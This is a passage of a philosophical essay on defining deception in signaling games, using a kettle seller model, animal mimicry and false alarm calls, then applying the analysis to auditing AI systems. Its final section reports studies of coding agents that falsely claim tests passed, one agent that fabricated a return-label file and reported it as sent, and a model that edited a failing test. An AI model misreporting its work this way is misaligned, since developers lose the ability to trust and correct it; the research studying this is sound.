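Not everyone accepts that result. Fallis and Lewis mention several researchers who think preventing someone from becoming better informed is enough to count as deception. An honest seller would have made the buyer certain that the kettle was faulty, while this one leaves her probability at 0.5. Fallis and Lewis reply that this keeps her in the dark but doesn't deceive her. That seems right, because a seller who said nothing about his goods would have the same effect on her, and we wouldn't call him a deceiver.

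Receivers can also ignore signals when nobody has any reason to lie. Shea and colleagues describe a game in which sender and receiver want the same outcome, but one state is much more common than the other. The sender uses one signal for both states, and the receiver always does what suits the common one. Populations in evolutionary models often end up in this situation, called a *pooling equilibrium*. Someone who tries to use signals informatively does badly there, because most of the signals she responds to mean nothing. So the fact that a receiver ignores a signal is not by itself evidence of past deception.

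The conclusion about q = 1 also assumes that buyers have adjusted to the seller's habits. Suppose he switches overnight from q = 1/4 to q = 1. His regular customers keep buying whatever he calls "fine", because until yesterday he was right four times in five. Half of what they buy is now faulty, and they lose 0.5 per purchase on average. He is clearly misleading them, even though the word carries no information at his new rate.

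*Problems for Predictive Information* (2020) discusses a similar case, the scarlet kingsnake, a harmless species with bands like those of the venomous eastern coral snake. Coral snakes died out in the Sandhills region of North Carolina around 1960. The biologists Akcali and Pfennig examined kingsnake specimens from the following decades and found that the local kingsnakes had come to resemble coral snakes more precisely. Over the same period, kingsnakes in other regions did not change in this way, and neither did similar snakes in the Sandhills that don't mimic anything. This suggests that predators in the Sandhills still avoided banded snakes, especially the best mimics.

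Since 1960, no banded snake in the Sandhills has been venomous, but a few other snakes there are, so bands lower the probability that a snake is venomous. On Skyrms's measure, the bands correctly inform predators that the snake is harmless, yet predators still avoid it. By the same measure, the last coral snake in the region misinformed predators about itself, because by then bands were no longer associated with venom.

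One could instead count frequencies over a longer period, so that the coral snakes of the past still make bands a sign of venom. This helps in the Sandhills, but *Problems for Predictive Information* points out that harmless mimics could in principle outnumber venomous snakes over the whole history of the signal. Another option is to use the probabilities that the receiver acts on, whether or not they match the facts. The paper objects that a storm would then carry information about Poseidon's anger to any Greek sailor who believed in Poseidon, although no such information was ever in the storm. This is a fair objection to a theory of how signals transfer information, but it matters less for a theory of deception, which is about the state the receiver ends up in. So q = 1 means that the seller leaves nobody further from the truth only once his customers have adjusted their expectations to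 his behavior.

### When she half believes him

At q = 0.6, the buyer hears "fine" about 500 sound items and 300 faulty ones, so a false "fine" misleads her by lowering the probability she assigns to the true state (faulty) from 0.5 to 300/800, or 0.375. But she still rejects the item, because accepting would give her 0.625 × 1 + 0.375 × (−2) = −0.125 on average, and rejecting gives her 0.

If the seller says nothing, the buyer knows the item is faulty, and accepting would give her −2. Rejecting is therefore her best response to either signal. The seller gets 0 whatever he says to a buyer who always rejects, so he can't gain by changing q. Since neither can do better by changing strategy alone, q = 0.6 and constant rejection form an equilibrium. The same argument works for every q from 1/2 to 1.

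The equilibrium is weak, however. Shea and colleagues call an equilibrium *strict* if anyone who changed strategy alone would do worse, but the seller would do no worse by lying more or less often, so nothing keeps him at 0.6. If he drifted below 1/2, a buyer who noticed would start accepting again, and his lies would start to benefit him.

The table compares the three rates over 1,000 items, assuming buyers have adjusted to each rate. As a rough measure of how much the seller misleads buyers in total, the fourth column multiplies the number of false reports by how much each one lowers the probability the buyer assigns to the true state.

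| q | False reports | Fall in probability of the true state | Total misleading | Faulty items sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 125 | 0.3 | 37.5 | 125 |
| 3/5 | 300 | 0.125 | 37.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 500 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

By this measure the seller misleads buyers exactly as much at q = 0.6 as at q = 1/4, but misleading them gets him 125 bad sales at q = 1/4 and none at q = 0.6. If deception is defined by its effect on beliefs, the two markets are equally deceptive, but if it is defined by what the deceiver gets people to do, he deceives buyers only at q = 1/4.

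Sobel avoids this choice by distinguishing deceptive messages from damaging ones. On his definition, the false "fine" at q = 0.6 is deceptive because silence would have revealed the truth to the buyer. He calls a message *damaging* if it leads the receiver to a worse decision than another available message would have. The false "fine" is not damaging, because the buyer leaves without the kettle either way.

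Relying on behavior is a problem because behavior depends on details that have little to do with the lie. Suppose the seller offers a discount worth 0.2 to the buyer. Without any signal, accepting would now be worth −0.3 to her, so she would still refuse. After "fine" at q = 0.6, accepting is worth 0.075, so she accepts, and if the kettle is faulty she loses 1.8. The signal changes her probabilities by the same amount as it did before the discount, when it looked harmless only because the price was a little too high for her to accept.

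The same goes for a buyer who believes the seller completely but has no money with her. She does what she would have done if he had said nothing. But she may come back tomorrow, or tell her sister where to find a good kettle. It would be odd to say he deceived her only if she comes back.

### Who requires success, and of what kind

The second clause of Artiga and Paternotte's functional definition requires a deceptive state to actually misinform. They explain this by comparing deceiving with convincing. If someone doesn't end up with the belief you wanted her to have, you haven't convinced her, and they think you haven't deceived her either. In a footnote, they count it as an advantage that the definition also describes failed attempts, which have the function of misinforming but don't do so. Krstić likewise requires both the function of misleading and success in misleading. Neither account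 requires the receiver to act, so a buyer who believes the signal but has no money still counts as deceived.

Birch's definition requires more, namely that the signal elicit some behavior in the receiver. He notes that a signal therefore can't be deceptive if the receiver fails to respond. He calls "deceive" a "success verb", meaning that it implies the process it describes was completed. Shea and colleagues also require success, and they require the most. A message with false content must get the receiver to behave in a way that benefits the sender and harms the receiver. If it only has the potential to do this, they call it attempted deception.

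By contrast, Artiga and Paternotte's definition in *Deception as Mimicry* has no success condition. A trait is deceptive if its function is to cause a false representation by copying something. When they restate their earlier definition in that paper, they give only the clause about function. They had earlier written that Bill Clinton deceived those who believed his denial of an affair, but here they say that his sentence deceptively mimics an honest statement, which doesn't depend on anyone believing it.

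The next table applies these definitions to the five failures. It assumes that the seller is always trying to mislead the buyer, that buyers have adjusted to his rate, and that "fine" means "sound" in a market where buyers respond to it.

| What goes wrong | Fallis and Lewis | Birch | Shea and colleagues | Function and success (Artiga and Paternotte, Krstić) | Function alone (mimicry) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
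| She doesn't hear him (q = 1/4) | deceptive kind of signal | deceptive kind of signal | attempt | attempt | deceptive |
| She learns nothing (q = 1) | not deceptive | not deceptive | not even an attempt | attempt | deceptive |
| She is partly persuaded but rejects (q = 0.6) | not deceptive | not deceptive | not even an attempt | depends on what "misinform" means | deceptive |
| She pays with a forged note (q = 1/4) | deceptive kind of signal | deceptive kind of signal | attempt | deception | deceptive |
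| The kettle is sound after all (q = 1/4) | not deceptive | not deceptive | not even an attempt | attempt | deceptive |

Fallis and Lewis, like Birch, mainly classify a signal sent in a state. At q = 1/4, saying "fine" of faulty goods usually gets the seller a sale, so it is still a deceptive kind of signal when a noisy cart keeps a buyer from hearing it. Birch is defining a feature of strategies, and a strategy of false alarms is still one when a listener is out of earshot. Read that way, his definition doesn't settle whether the unheard "fine" was itself deceptive, though his footnote could mean that it wasn't, because this buyer didn't respond.

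When q = 0.6, whether the seller deceives the buyer under the two-clause definition depends on what counts as misinforming. If moving her probabilities away from the truth is enough, he deceives her even though she doesn't buy the kettle. If she has to represent the kettle as sound, he may not have deceived her, since she now thinks there is a 3/8 chance that it is faulty and isn't confident enough to buy it.

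A success condition can also be hard to apply when a signal prevents a change in the receiver's beliefs. Suppose the kettle is cracked, but the buyer already thinks it is sound. She is about to turn it over and look for cracks when the seller says "it's fine", and she puts it down. Her probabilities would have changed if he had kept quiet, but a test that compares them just before and just after he speaks would find no deception. In *Deception as Mimicry*, Artiga and Paternotte suggest that maintaining a false representation should count as deception as much as producing one. This gives the natural verdict that the seller deceives her.

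Much of the disagreement comes from assuming that either both the verb "deceive" and the adjective "deceptive" require success or neither does. The verb does seem to require success, but the adjective doesn't. A mushroom can be poisonous without having poisoned anyone, and a false advertisement that nobody reads is deceptive even though it deceives nobody. Artiga and Paternotte's earlier argument about "convincing" therefore supports a success condition for single acts of deceiving, but not for deceptive traits or kinds of signal. Their later definition is about traits, so leaving the condition out is appropriate.

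### Animals that ignore false alarms

Biologists already call some signals deceptive even when receivers ignore them. Wheeler and Hammerschmidt (2012), in *Proximate Factors Underpinning Receiver Responses to Deceptive False Alarm Calls*, report that tufted capuchins often ignore the deceptive predator alarms that others give when competing for food. If a call had to succeed to be deceptive, that finding would be contradictory. Birch wants a definition that guides biologists' research, so this usage is some evidence against reading his footnote strictly.

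Wheeler and Hammerschmidt consider two explanations for why the monkeys don't respond. Listeners may hear subtle differences between a false alarm and one that a predator has provoked. Or they may respond differently to the same call depending on the situation.

In the model, these are different failures. If the calls sound different, the false alarm is a signal of its own, and monkeys who ignore it have understood it correctly. Similarly, if the seller's voice shook whenever he lied, "fine" in a shaky voice would mean that the kettle was faulty. If the calls sound the same, monkeys who ignore the call are relying on what they know about the situation, as a customer might distrust a seller only on days when his rent is due. They would sometimes ignore a real predator alarm given near food.

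When a monkey carries on eating after a call, an observer can't easily tell why. The monkey may not have noticed the call, or it may have become slightly more wary but decided that the food was worth the risk. The model distinguishes these cases by the receiver's probabilities, but a field biologist can observe only behavior.

Playing recorded calls can separate some of the possibilities. Cunha and Griesser (2021), in *Who do you trust?*, studied Siberian jays, which live in territorial groups. Jays give warning calls at perched predators, but neighbors that intrude on a territory can give the same calls with no predator present, to get at food. Breeding birds often ignore these false calls. In field experiments, breeders fled sooner and returned later after hearing recordings of former group members than after hearing neighbors or unknown birds. They were evidently judging the caller as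 well as the call.

These results also show that success comes in degrees. A neighbor whose call gets the breeders off the food late and briefly still gains a little time there. Any definition based only on whether the receiver responded must therefore set a threshold for what counts as a response.

How many false signals receivers will tolerate depends on how much a mistake would harm them. Cunha and Griesser attribute deceptive warning calls to the high risk of ignoring a warning. Suppose that fleeing reduces a bird's fitness by 1 unit and failing to flee from a real predator reduces it by 100. The bird should flee whenever the probability of a predator is above 1 in 100, so it should respond even if callers raise 98 false alarms for every real one. The kettle buyer, by contrast, stops listening once more than one "fine" in three is false. The danger of ignoring a real alarm may be why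 the fork-tailed drongo, which Birch mentions, can regularly scare meerkats off their prey with false alarms and steal it.

Receivers don't always become more skeptical where lying is more common. *Do golden snub-nosed monkeys use deceptive alarm calls during competition for food?* reports that apparently deceptive alarms were more common when competition for food was high, and that the rate of response to alarms was also highest then. The researchers found insufficient evidence of any counterstrategy. They also caution that the call may be a general alert or a sign of distress in a tense situation, in which case the monkeys that respond may not be deceived.

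### Telling the truth to someone who doesn't believe you

People can exploit distrust that they expect from others. In Artiga and Paternotte's example of a double bluff, a woman wants a man who distrusts her to take a road she believes is dangerous. So she truthfully warns him against it, and he concludes that it must be safe.

The seller could do the same. Suppose he calls three quarters of his faulty goods "fine" but only a quarter of his sound ones. A buyer who has learned this thinks that a kettle he calls "fine" has a 0.25 chance of being sound. If he wants to keep a sound kettle for himself, he can truthfully call it "fine", and her probability that it is sound falls from 0.5 to 0.25. The accuracy test correctly counts this as misleading, because it ignores what "fine" means in English. A definition that requires false content has more difficulty with this case, unless it derives meaning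 from use, so that "fine" has come to mean "faulty" in his shop.

Sobel notes that some experimenters who study lying, including Gneezy, and Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi, treat a message as a lie if it doesn't match the state. That works well for counting lies, but the double bluff would count as honest. So would the seller who mistakes a scratch for a crack, if the state is the kettle's real condition. To find these cases, an experimenter would have to ask senders what they believe and what they expect receivers to conclude.

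A lie can also fail because the listener can infer the truth from it. Sobel's example is *puffery*, such as letters of recommendation that overstate everyone's abilities by an amount that readers know and allow for. If a seller called sound goods "perfect" and faulty goods "fine", an experienced buyer who heard "fine" would know that the kettle was faulty. The word is just as false at q = 1, but there she learns nothing from it.

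The seller may still deceive a newcomer who takes "fine" at face value. Sobel judges a message by the beliefs the sender expects it to produce, so a seller who mistakes an experienced buyer for a newcomer sends a message that is deceptive given his expectations, even though she isn't fooled. Sobel also says that a receiver who ignores the sender cannot be deceived. The two statements conflict only when the sender is wrong about his audience, and in that case one would want to call the message an attempt to deceive.

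### Attempts without intention

A person who lies and isn't believed has attempted to deceive because he meant to. Monkeys, fireflies and simple learning processes may not mean to do anything, so attempted deception needs a different definition for them.

Shea and colleagues distinguish deception from attempted deception, which works well in their own mating game. If 300 low-quality males send the high-quality signal, females accept half of them, so there are 150 cases of deception and 150 of attempted deception. The failures help to keep the system stable, because if females accepted more often, every low-quality male would do better to send the signal and the system would break down. Counting only the successes would leave out half of these signals and part of the reason males keep sending them.

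Outside that game, the definition excludes some attempts to deceive and includes some honest mistakes. It depends on false content, and Shea and colleagues hold that no signal has functional content if the receiver responds to every signal in the same way. So when buyers always reject, the seller doesn't count as even attempting to deceive them, even if he is trying to. The definition also excludes the man who means to lie but tells the truth by mistake. It includes a seller with disorganized shelves who calls a faulty kettle "fine" in good faith, because his message has false content and could benefit him at the buyer's expense. This can't happen in their model, where the sender always knows the state, but real senders make mistakes.

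The footnote in Artiga and Paternotte suggests a better definition: an attempted deception is a signal whose function is to misinform but which fails to misinform. An ignored capuchin alarm counts as an attempt if monkeys give such calls because earlier calls misled others, but a call prompted by a shadow doesn't count, whether or not anyone responds. The definition also covers a seller who means to mislead but tells the truth by mistake.

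Its weakness is that a function without intention needs past successes, and it is unclear how long the function lasts after the successes stop. Suppose the seller who learns from an urn has told nine successful lies, so that his urn holds ten "fine" balls and one for silence, and buyers then stop accepting. In the simple version of the model, a failed sale leaves the urn unchanged, so he goes on calling ten out of every eleven faulty items "fine" indefinitely. He does so because the nine earlier lies misled people, which is a good reason to call his next few lies attempts to deceive. After 10,000 refusals, that explanation is still true, but it seems more like an explanation of how he picked up a pointless habit. Under Godfrey-Smith's modern history theory, the function would have lapsed by then, but the theory doesn't specify when.

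Birch could reply that biologists don't need the concept of attempted deception, because they can describe a strategy of false alarms and say how often it works. That is enough for kinds of signal, and more informative than sorting them into successes and attempts. But it doesn't help with a single use of a signal, which either misled someone or didn't. It also matters whether we count successful deceptions or attempts. Between q = 1/4 and q = 0.6, the number of faulty goods sold falls from 125 to 0 while the number of lies rises from 125 to 300. Sales fall because customers stop trusting the seller, but someone who counted only successful deceptions would conclude that he had become honest.

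## Signals that mislead in some states and inform in others

When the seller with q = 1/4 says "fine", he brings the buyer closer to the truth 500 times and takes her further from it 125 times. If a receiver is right about how senders use a signal, then whenever it misleads her in one state, it must inform her in another.

### Why a misleading signal must also inform

A signal cannot lower the probability of the true state in every state where the sender uses it. After the signal, the receiver assigns zero probability to states where the sender never uses it, so her probabilities for the states where he does use it must add up to 1. Before the signal, they added up to at most 1, so if the signal lowers the probability of one of these states, it must raise the probability of another.

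The argument assumes only that the receiver applies Bayes' rule to the sender's actual strategy. It holds for any number of states, no matter who gains and whether or not the strategies are in equilibrium.

We can measure the effect in bits by dividing the new probability of the true state by the old one and taking the logarithm to base 2. When the seller says "fine" of sound goods, the change is log₂(0.8/0.5), or +0.68 bits. When he says it of faulty goods, the change is log₂(0.2/0.5), or −1.32 bits. The change from a lie is about twice as large as the change from a true report, but only a fifth of his "fine" reports are lies, so the average change is 0.8 × 0.68 − 0.2 × 1.32 = +0.28 bits.

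This average can never be negative, and the same is true of any *proper scoring rule*, such as the logarithmic or Brier rule. A proper scoring rule is a measure of accuracy by which people expect their own probabilities to score best. After a signal, the receiver therefore expects her new probabilities to score better than her old ones, unless the signal didn't change them. If she is right about the sender's strategy, her new probabilities match how often each state occurs when he uses that signal, so her accuracy does improve on average. A signal that makes her less accurate in one state must then make her more accurate in another. By the Brier rule, "fine" improves the buyer's score by 0.42 when the goods are sound and worsens it by 0.78 when they are faulty, for an average improvement of 0.18.

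*Posterior Probabilities* (Hart and Rinott 2020) shows that if we fix the state and average over the signals the sender might use in it, the receiver's probability for that state rises, unless the signals carry no information about it. When the goods are faulty, the buyer's probability that they are faulty falls to 0.2 a quarter of the time, when the seller lies, and rises to 1 the rest of the time, when he stays silent. Her average probability is therefore 0.8, up from 0.5, so the seller's signaling as a whole informs her even when the goods are faulty.

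Hart and Rinott warn that whether a signal misleads can depend on how finely we divide the states. In terms of kettles, their example has equal numbers of faulty, old but sound, and new and sound ones. The seller says "fine" of 3/8 of the faulty kettles, 1/2 of the old ones and 3/4 of the new ones. The buyer cares only whether a kettle is sound, and her initial probability that it is sound is 0.667. If the kettle is old but sound, the seller is equally likely to say "fine", which raises her probability to 0.769, or to stay silent, which lowers it to 0.545. The average is 0.657, slightly lower than her initial probability. The seller's practice therefore informs her about sound kettles in general but slightly misleads her about old but sound ones.

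### When the receiver is wrong about the sender

None of this holds if the receiver expects a different strategy from the one the sender uses. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) gives a formula for how far her probabilities then drift. Suppose signals follow a rule σ, but she updates as if they came from a mixture, with weight τ on σ and weight 1 − τ on another rule ρ. Her average posterior for a state differs from her prior by

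(1 − τ) × Σ P(state | m) × [σ(m) − ρ(m)]

Here σ(m) and ρ(m) are the overall frequencies of signal m under the two rules, and the sum runs over all signals. If τ is 1, she expects the actual rule and there is no drift.

This formula applies to the mixed market, where three sellers in four are honest and the fourth calls everything "fine". A buyer who can't recognize the fourth seller gives his rule a weight of 1/4. He says "fine" with probability 1 and an honest seller says it with probability 0.5. The buyer's probability that goods are sound is 0.8 after "fine" and 0 after silence, so the drift in the fourth seller's shop is 0.75 × 0.8 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.3. She is 80 percent sure that each item he shows her is sound, although half are faulty. His "fine" lowers her accuracy by an average of 0.32 bits, which couldn't happen if she knew which rule he followed.

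Even so, he informs her about his sound goods. To mislead her every time, he would have to say "fine" only of faulty goods and keep quiet about sound ones. A buyer who didn't know this would be fairly sure that his faulty goods were sound and certain that his sound goods were faulty.

She would probably find out after a few purchases, but a mistaken expectation can last a long time if checking is dangerous. If predators in the Sandhills still took bands as a sign of venom decades after the coral snakes died out, every banded snake there misled them.

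### Whether every signal can deceive

Kant argued in the *Groundwork* that it would be self-defeating for everyone to lie whenever it was to their advantage. Skyrms claimed to have refuted him with a game in which, at equilibrium, every signal the sender sends deceives the receiver. If deceiving someone requires making her less accurate, no such game can exist, because at equilibrium the receiver's probabilities match the sender's strategy.

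Skyrms avoids this result because he counts a signal as misinformation if it raises the probability of any false state. A signal that raises the probabilities of two states is therefore misinformation whenever senders use it, since at least one of the two must be false. Raising both requires at least one other state whose probability falls, so with only two states the seller can't deceive the buyer every time, even by Skyrms's definition.

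One example has three equally likely states. The sender always rules out one of the two false states, chosen at random, so the receiver's probabilities go from 1/3 each to 1/2, 1/2 and 0. An act that matches the true state gives the sender a payoff of 2 and the receiver 10. For each pair of states, there is also a compromise act that gives the sender 10 and the receiver 8 if either state in the pair is true. All other outcomes give both of them 0.

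The receiver chooses the compromise, which is worth 8 to her, because guessing between the two remaining states would be worth only 5. Neither side can gain by changing strategy alone. Every signal raises the probability of a false state. The sender also gets 8 more, and the receiver 2 less, than they would with full information, so the sender always deceives her by Skyrms's definition. But every signal is also true and raises the probability of the true state by 0.58 bits.

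According to Fallis and Lewis, Skyrms's own example also works this way, because each of its signals rules out a false state. Fallis (2015), in *Skyrms on the Possibility of Universal Deception*, objects that these signals merely leave the receiver less well informed than she could have been, and that Kant would not have considered this deception. But he accepts that Skyrms has shown that universal deception is possible in a wider sense of "deception", one that the philosophers Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan defended in 1977.

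Fallis and Lewis note that system 1.2, their example of deception at equilibrium, is not universal deception either, because M2 informs the male when amphibious females send it. They make this point about one example, but at every equilibrium, each misleading signal must inform the receiver in some other state.

Universal deception is possible on Sobel's definition, which compares a message with the other messages available. Suppose the sender in the three-state example has three more messages that she never uses, each of which would convince the receiver of a different state. She could then always reveal the true state, so every message she does send is deceptive, though none would be if the extra messages were unavailable. The dispute is therefore mostly about whether to compare the receiver's beliefs after a message with the receiver's earlier beliefs or with what the receiver could have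 learned.

Kant's claim was about everyone lying, not about every signal misleading. In a market where all sellers have q = 1/4, everyone lies and every lie misleads. If every seller lied whenever he hoped to gain by it, q would rise to 1 and "fine" would no longer mislead or sell anything, which is close to what Kant had in mind. But this doesn't happen in every game. In Game 3, the amphibious females' borrowed signal eventually misleads nobody but still gets them the response they want.

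### The firefly at equilibrium

Under the accuracy test, the *Photuris* firefly's false mating flash no longer misleads males who have adjusted to it, which is the test's most awkward result. *Maybe Lying Can't Exist* gives probabilities for a simplified version of this case.

| | Mate nearby | Predator nearby | Nothing nearby |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any flash | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| After a flash, when the mimicry is new | 1 | 0 | 0 |
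| After a flash, once males have adjusted | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |

Once males have adjusted, the flash doubles both the probability of a mate and the probability of a predator. A male who sees it becomes more accurate whichever of them sent it, so the flash isn't even a signal that misleads in some states and informs in others.

Using a different measure of accuracy helps only in special cases. Suppose the initial probabilities are 0.6 for a mate, 0.1 for a predator and 0.3 for nothing. When a predator flashes, the male's Brier score worsens from 1.26 to 1.47, although the probability of a predator has risen. Fallis and Lewis regard ruling out a false possibility as progress, so they would probably count this result against the Brier rule. They had already criticized the rule in a 2016 article. The example also works only if mates are common. Skyrms and Barrett assume that fireflies of either genus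 are usually not interested in mating or eating, and when "nothing" is by far the most likely state, the flash counts as informative under the Brier rule too.

A better way to defend the ordinary verdict is to ask what the male needs to know. If he only needs to know whether a mate is nearby, the flash raises his probability that one is from 1/3 to 2/3. When a predator sent the flash, no mate is nearby, so the flash misleads him even though he has updated his probability correctly.

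A reader's comment on *Maybe Lying Can't Exist* describes a human case with the same structure. Suppose 49 percent of people are good and truthful, 49 percent are evil and truthful, and 2 percent are evil liars. You ask a stranger whether he is good, and he says yes. His answer raises the probability that he is an evil liar from 0.02 to 0.04 but lowers the probability that he is evil from 0.51 to 0.04. If he is an evil liar, his answer has misled you about whether he is good.

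The question has to come from the receiver's decision, however. If we could ask "is it this state?" about each state in turn, we would be back to Skyrms's test, because a signal that raises the probability of a false state always misleads about whether that state is the true one. Another comment on the essay suggests asking how well the male expects to do by approaching. A predator's flash raises that expectation even though approaching will kill him.

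The test gives sensible results for system 1.1 of the mating game, where land-living and amphibious females share the signal M1. M1 raises the payoff the male expects from going to the beach from 5.3 to 8, which is exactly what he gets there. But M1 has the same effect in system 1.2, so the test also classifies as non-deceptive a signal that Fallis and Lewis regard as definitely deceptive. Those who think a male can be misled about the female herself, and not just about where to take her, won't accept that result.

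In 2021, Fallis and Lewis instead used the signal's propositional content to explain how the flash misleads. Their explanation fails if the content is "a mate or a predator", since that is true whichever one flashes.

Skyrms and Barrett show how the account of content given by Shea and colleagues excludes the predator from what the flash means. The sender benefits from the male's approach if she is a mate or a hungry predator, but the male benefits only if she is a mate. The account counts the smaller of the two benefits in each state, which leaves only the mate, so the flash means "I am a *Photinus* ready to mate". A predator's flash is then false, even if the male knows the odds that a flash comes from a predator.

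This explains why biologists call the flash deceptive. It less clearly shows that the male has been misled, since he may have estimated the danger exactly right when he approached. Artiga and Paternotte avoid this difficulty by requiring the male's own representation of what is there to have false content.

Accounts that appeal to content also leave a mixture of honest and deceptive uses. On these accounts, the flash gets its meaning from the fireflies that use it to find mates, so it must be true in some uses, or at least have been true in the past.

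### From pairs to a verdict on the word

If every misleading signal also informs, it is unclear whether the signal itself can be called deceptive. *Comment on “Deception as Cooperation”* (2021), an online essay about Martínez's argument for judging whole codes, concedes that calling one word in a shared code deceptive seems odd, but accepts doing so. We then need a rule for deciding from a word's effects in each state whether the word is deceptive.

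One rule is to call a signal deceptive if it misleads in any state where senders use it. Sobel applies a similar rule to strategies, calling a strategy deceptive if it sends a deceptive message in at least one state. The rule is good for detecting that some deception occurs, but it is a very harsh way to classify words, because a single lie by a seller who has been honest for thirty years makes "fine" a deceptive word. Unless we add a condition about benefit or function, it also classifies as deceptive any word that people sometimes use misleadingly by mistake.

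Another rule is that a signal is deceptive only if it misleads in most of its uses. In system 1.2, only 2/9 of M1 signals come from amphibious females and mislead the male, so M1 is not deceptive under this rule. Oddly, the share of misleading uses is always smaller than the prior probability of the states where the signal misleads, because the share is the posterior probability of those states, which the signal has lowered. If sound and faulty goods are equally likely, less than half of the uses of "fine" can mislead at any value of q, so no seller's use of "fine" could count as deceptive.

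He could fail it if his stock got worse. The next table keeps q at 1/4 and changes only the proportion of faulty goods, assuming buyers know that proportion.

| Goods that are faulty | Uses of "fine" that mislead | Misleads in any state? | Misleads in most uses? | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6% | yes | no | +0.12 bits |
| 50% | 20% | yes | no | +0.28 bits |
| 90% | 69% | yes | yes | +0.24 bits |

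When 90 percent of the goods are faulty, most uses of "fine" mislead, even though the seller treats sound and faulty goods as before. At the original payoffs, buyers would refuse to buy. But if a sound item were worth 10 to them instead of 1, they would buy when the seller said "fine" and refuse when he didn't, so most of his sales would come from lies.

Alarm calls are an example, because predators are rare. Skyrms and Barrett note that in some species most alarm calls are false. Suppose a predator is present 1 percent of the time and always provokes a call, and that animals also call 5 percent of the time when there is no predator. Then about 83 percent of calls are false. If we judged a signal by most of its uses, we would have to call this alarm deceptive, even if every false alarm came from a nervous animal that had seen a shadow.

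Averaging the changes in accuracy accounts for both their size and their number, but it never classifies a signal as deceptive if the receiver knows the sender's strategy. Under any proper scoring rule, the average is then positive unless the signal leaves her probabilities unchanged. M1 in system 1.2 scores +0.82 bits, and the alarm call that is usually false scores +0.48. Averaging the receiver's payoffs has the same limitation, because if she always chooses the best act given her probabilities, listening to the signal can't leave her worse off on average than ignoring it. A negative average, like that of the fourth seller in the mixed market, shows that she is mistaken about the sender, but a sender can lie often without producing one.

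*Comment on “Deception as Cooperation”* suggests a distinction that doesn't involve counting, between signals designed to reflect what matters for a decision and signals designed to control other people's decisions. By that standard, we might object to M1 even in system 1.1, where it groups two kinds of female together because that gets them both to the beach. But this standard concerns why the code groups cases as it does, and it can lead us to object to a signal that misleads nobody.

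Reporting a signal's effect in each state, and how often senders use it there, is more informative than giving one verdict on the signal. But even these effects can depend on the prior. Suppose 80 percent of the females in system 1.2 are aquatic and each of the other two kinds makes up 10 percent, with no change in anyone's strategy. After M1, the male still assigns a probability of 2/9 to the female being amphibious. When the three kinds were equally common, M1 lowered that probability from 1/3, so an amphibious female who sent it misled him. Now M1 raises it from 1/10, so she informs him.

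## Auditing AI systems: judging single outputs or patterns of outputs

An AI system may mislead its users only on the rare occasions when something has gone wrong. A *coding agent*, for example, edits files, runs commands and then tells a developer what it has done. Suppose one such agent reports "all tests passed" whenever they did, and also after a quarter of the runs in which some failed. The seller at q = 1/4 treats faulty goods the same way, but half of the seller's goods were faulty, whereas the agent's tests might fail in only one run in twenty. An auditor who checks the agent's reports one at a time will find nearly all of them true, but one who looks only at failed runs will find that it misreports a quarter of them.

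### An AI system as a sender

| In the model | The seller | A coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| State | goods are sound or faulty | tests passed or some failed |
| Signal | "fine" | a report that the tests passed |
| Receiver's response | accepts or rejects | uses the code or investigates |
| Sender's strategy | how often he says "fine" of each sort of goods | the agent's policy |

An AI system's *policy* is the rule that assigns a probability to each possible output, given everything the system has received so far. A single sending is one complete report, however many text tokens it contains.

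Unlike the seller's customers, an auditor can restore the same situation a hundred times, run the agent from there and count how often it reports success. But the situation includes the whole conversation up to that point, so she can try only a tiny fraction of the situations the agent will meet. The agent can also word a report of success in many ways, and she has to decide which wordings count as the same signal.

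What the agent gains is less obvious. The closest equivalent to the seller's takings is probably the reward in training, a score that developers use to adjust a system towards outputs that graders prefer. Yang, He and colleagues (2026) warn in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* that an evaluator who credits claimed success without checking the records rewards the report instead of the work. If training reinforced false reports in this way, then on the functional accounts the function of those reports would be to mislead people, whether or not the agent intended anything.

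### What one transcript leaves open

Yang and colleagues describe a session in which a developer asked an agent to fix errors about missing database tables. The agent added code to create the tables and reported that they would now exist when the program needed them. The developer restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent re-examined its code only when challenged. The code was discarding every database command because each one began with a comment.

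The report was false, and it gave the developer a reason to stop looking for problems. It is harder to tell whether the report was deceptive. The agent may have mistakenly judged that its code worked. It may announce success after every edit without checking, so a developer who knew this would learn little from the announcement. Or training may have reinforced confident reports because people accept them more readily. The transcript would look the same in all three cases, so we would need other sessions or information about the agent's training to tell them apart.

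In a random sample of 435 reports from real sessions, Yang and colleagues found at least one *unfaithful* claim in 162, or 37 percent. They call a claim unfaithful if the agent's records contradict it or if it goes beyond what the records establish, so some unfaithful claims may be true. The definition also doesn't require the agent to have noticed the problem. The 37 percent therefore measures how often reports are unreliable, and the rate of deception could be much lower.

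Auditors can settle more when a transcript includes everything the agent saw. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on simulated everyday tasks involving email, shopping and similar services. In one task, the agent had to return a cabinet and forward the return label to a friend, but the label file was unreadable. One agent told the user so. Another wrote its own text file, gave it the original file's name, emailed it and reported that it had sent the printable label. That agent had encountered the unreadable file, had made the substitute itself and could have told the truth. This is a clear case of deception by Sobel's test, which compares a message with the others the sender could have sent. The agent that made up the label also scored higher for completing the task than the one that reported the problem.

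Zhang and colleagues treat an agent as knowing something only after it has appeared in the agent's own record, so the result of a command counts as known from the following turn. In effect, they include what the sender has observed in the state, the same change needed to handle the seller who overlooked a crack. This rule can still treat an agent as knowing something it missed, because an agent can overlook a failure in a long log, just as the seller can look straight at a crack and not notice it. Zhang and colleagues accept this and say that their labels concern observable reporting, whatever the agent's intent.

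An auditor has to read the model's report as well as the record of its actions. In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) gave a small model coding tasks whose tests could not all pass. A label based only on a record of the model's actions counted nine runs as falsely "done". In all nine, the model had edited the contradictory test, which may be bad work, but it had disclosed the edit in its report.

### Judging outputs one at a time

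The main reason to judge outputs individually is that a developer who relies on a false report is worse off even if the agent never makes another. *Truthful AI* (Evans et al., 2021), an early proposal for judging outputs this way, holds that AI systems should avoid *negligent falsehoods*, roughly false statements that the system could feasibly have recognized as likely to be false. This standard disregards the system's other outputs, why it made the statement, and how any particular listener reacted. It almost always allows the system to stay silent.

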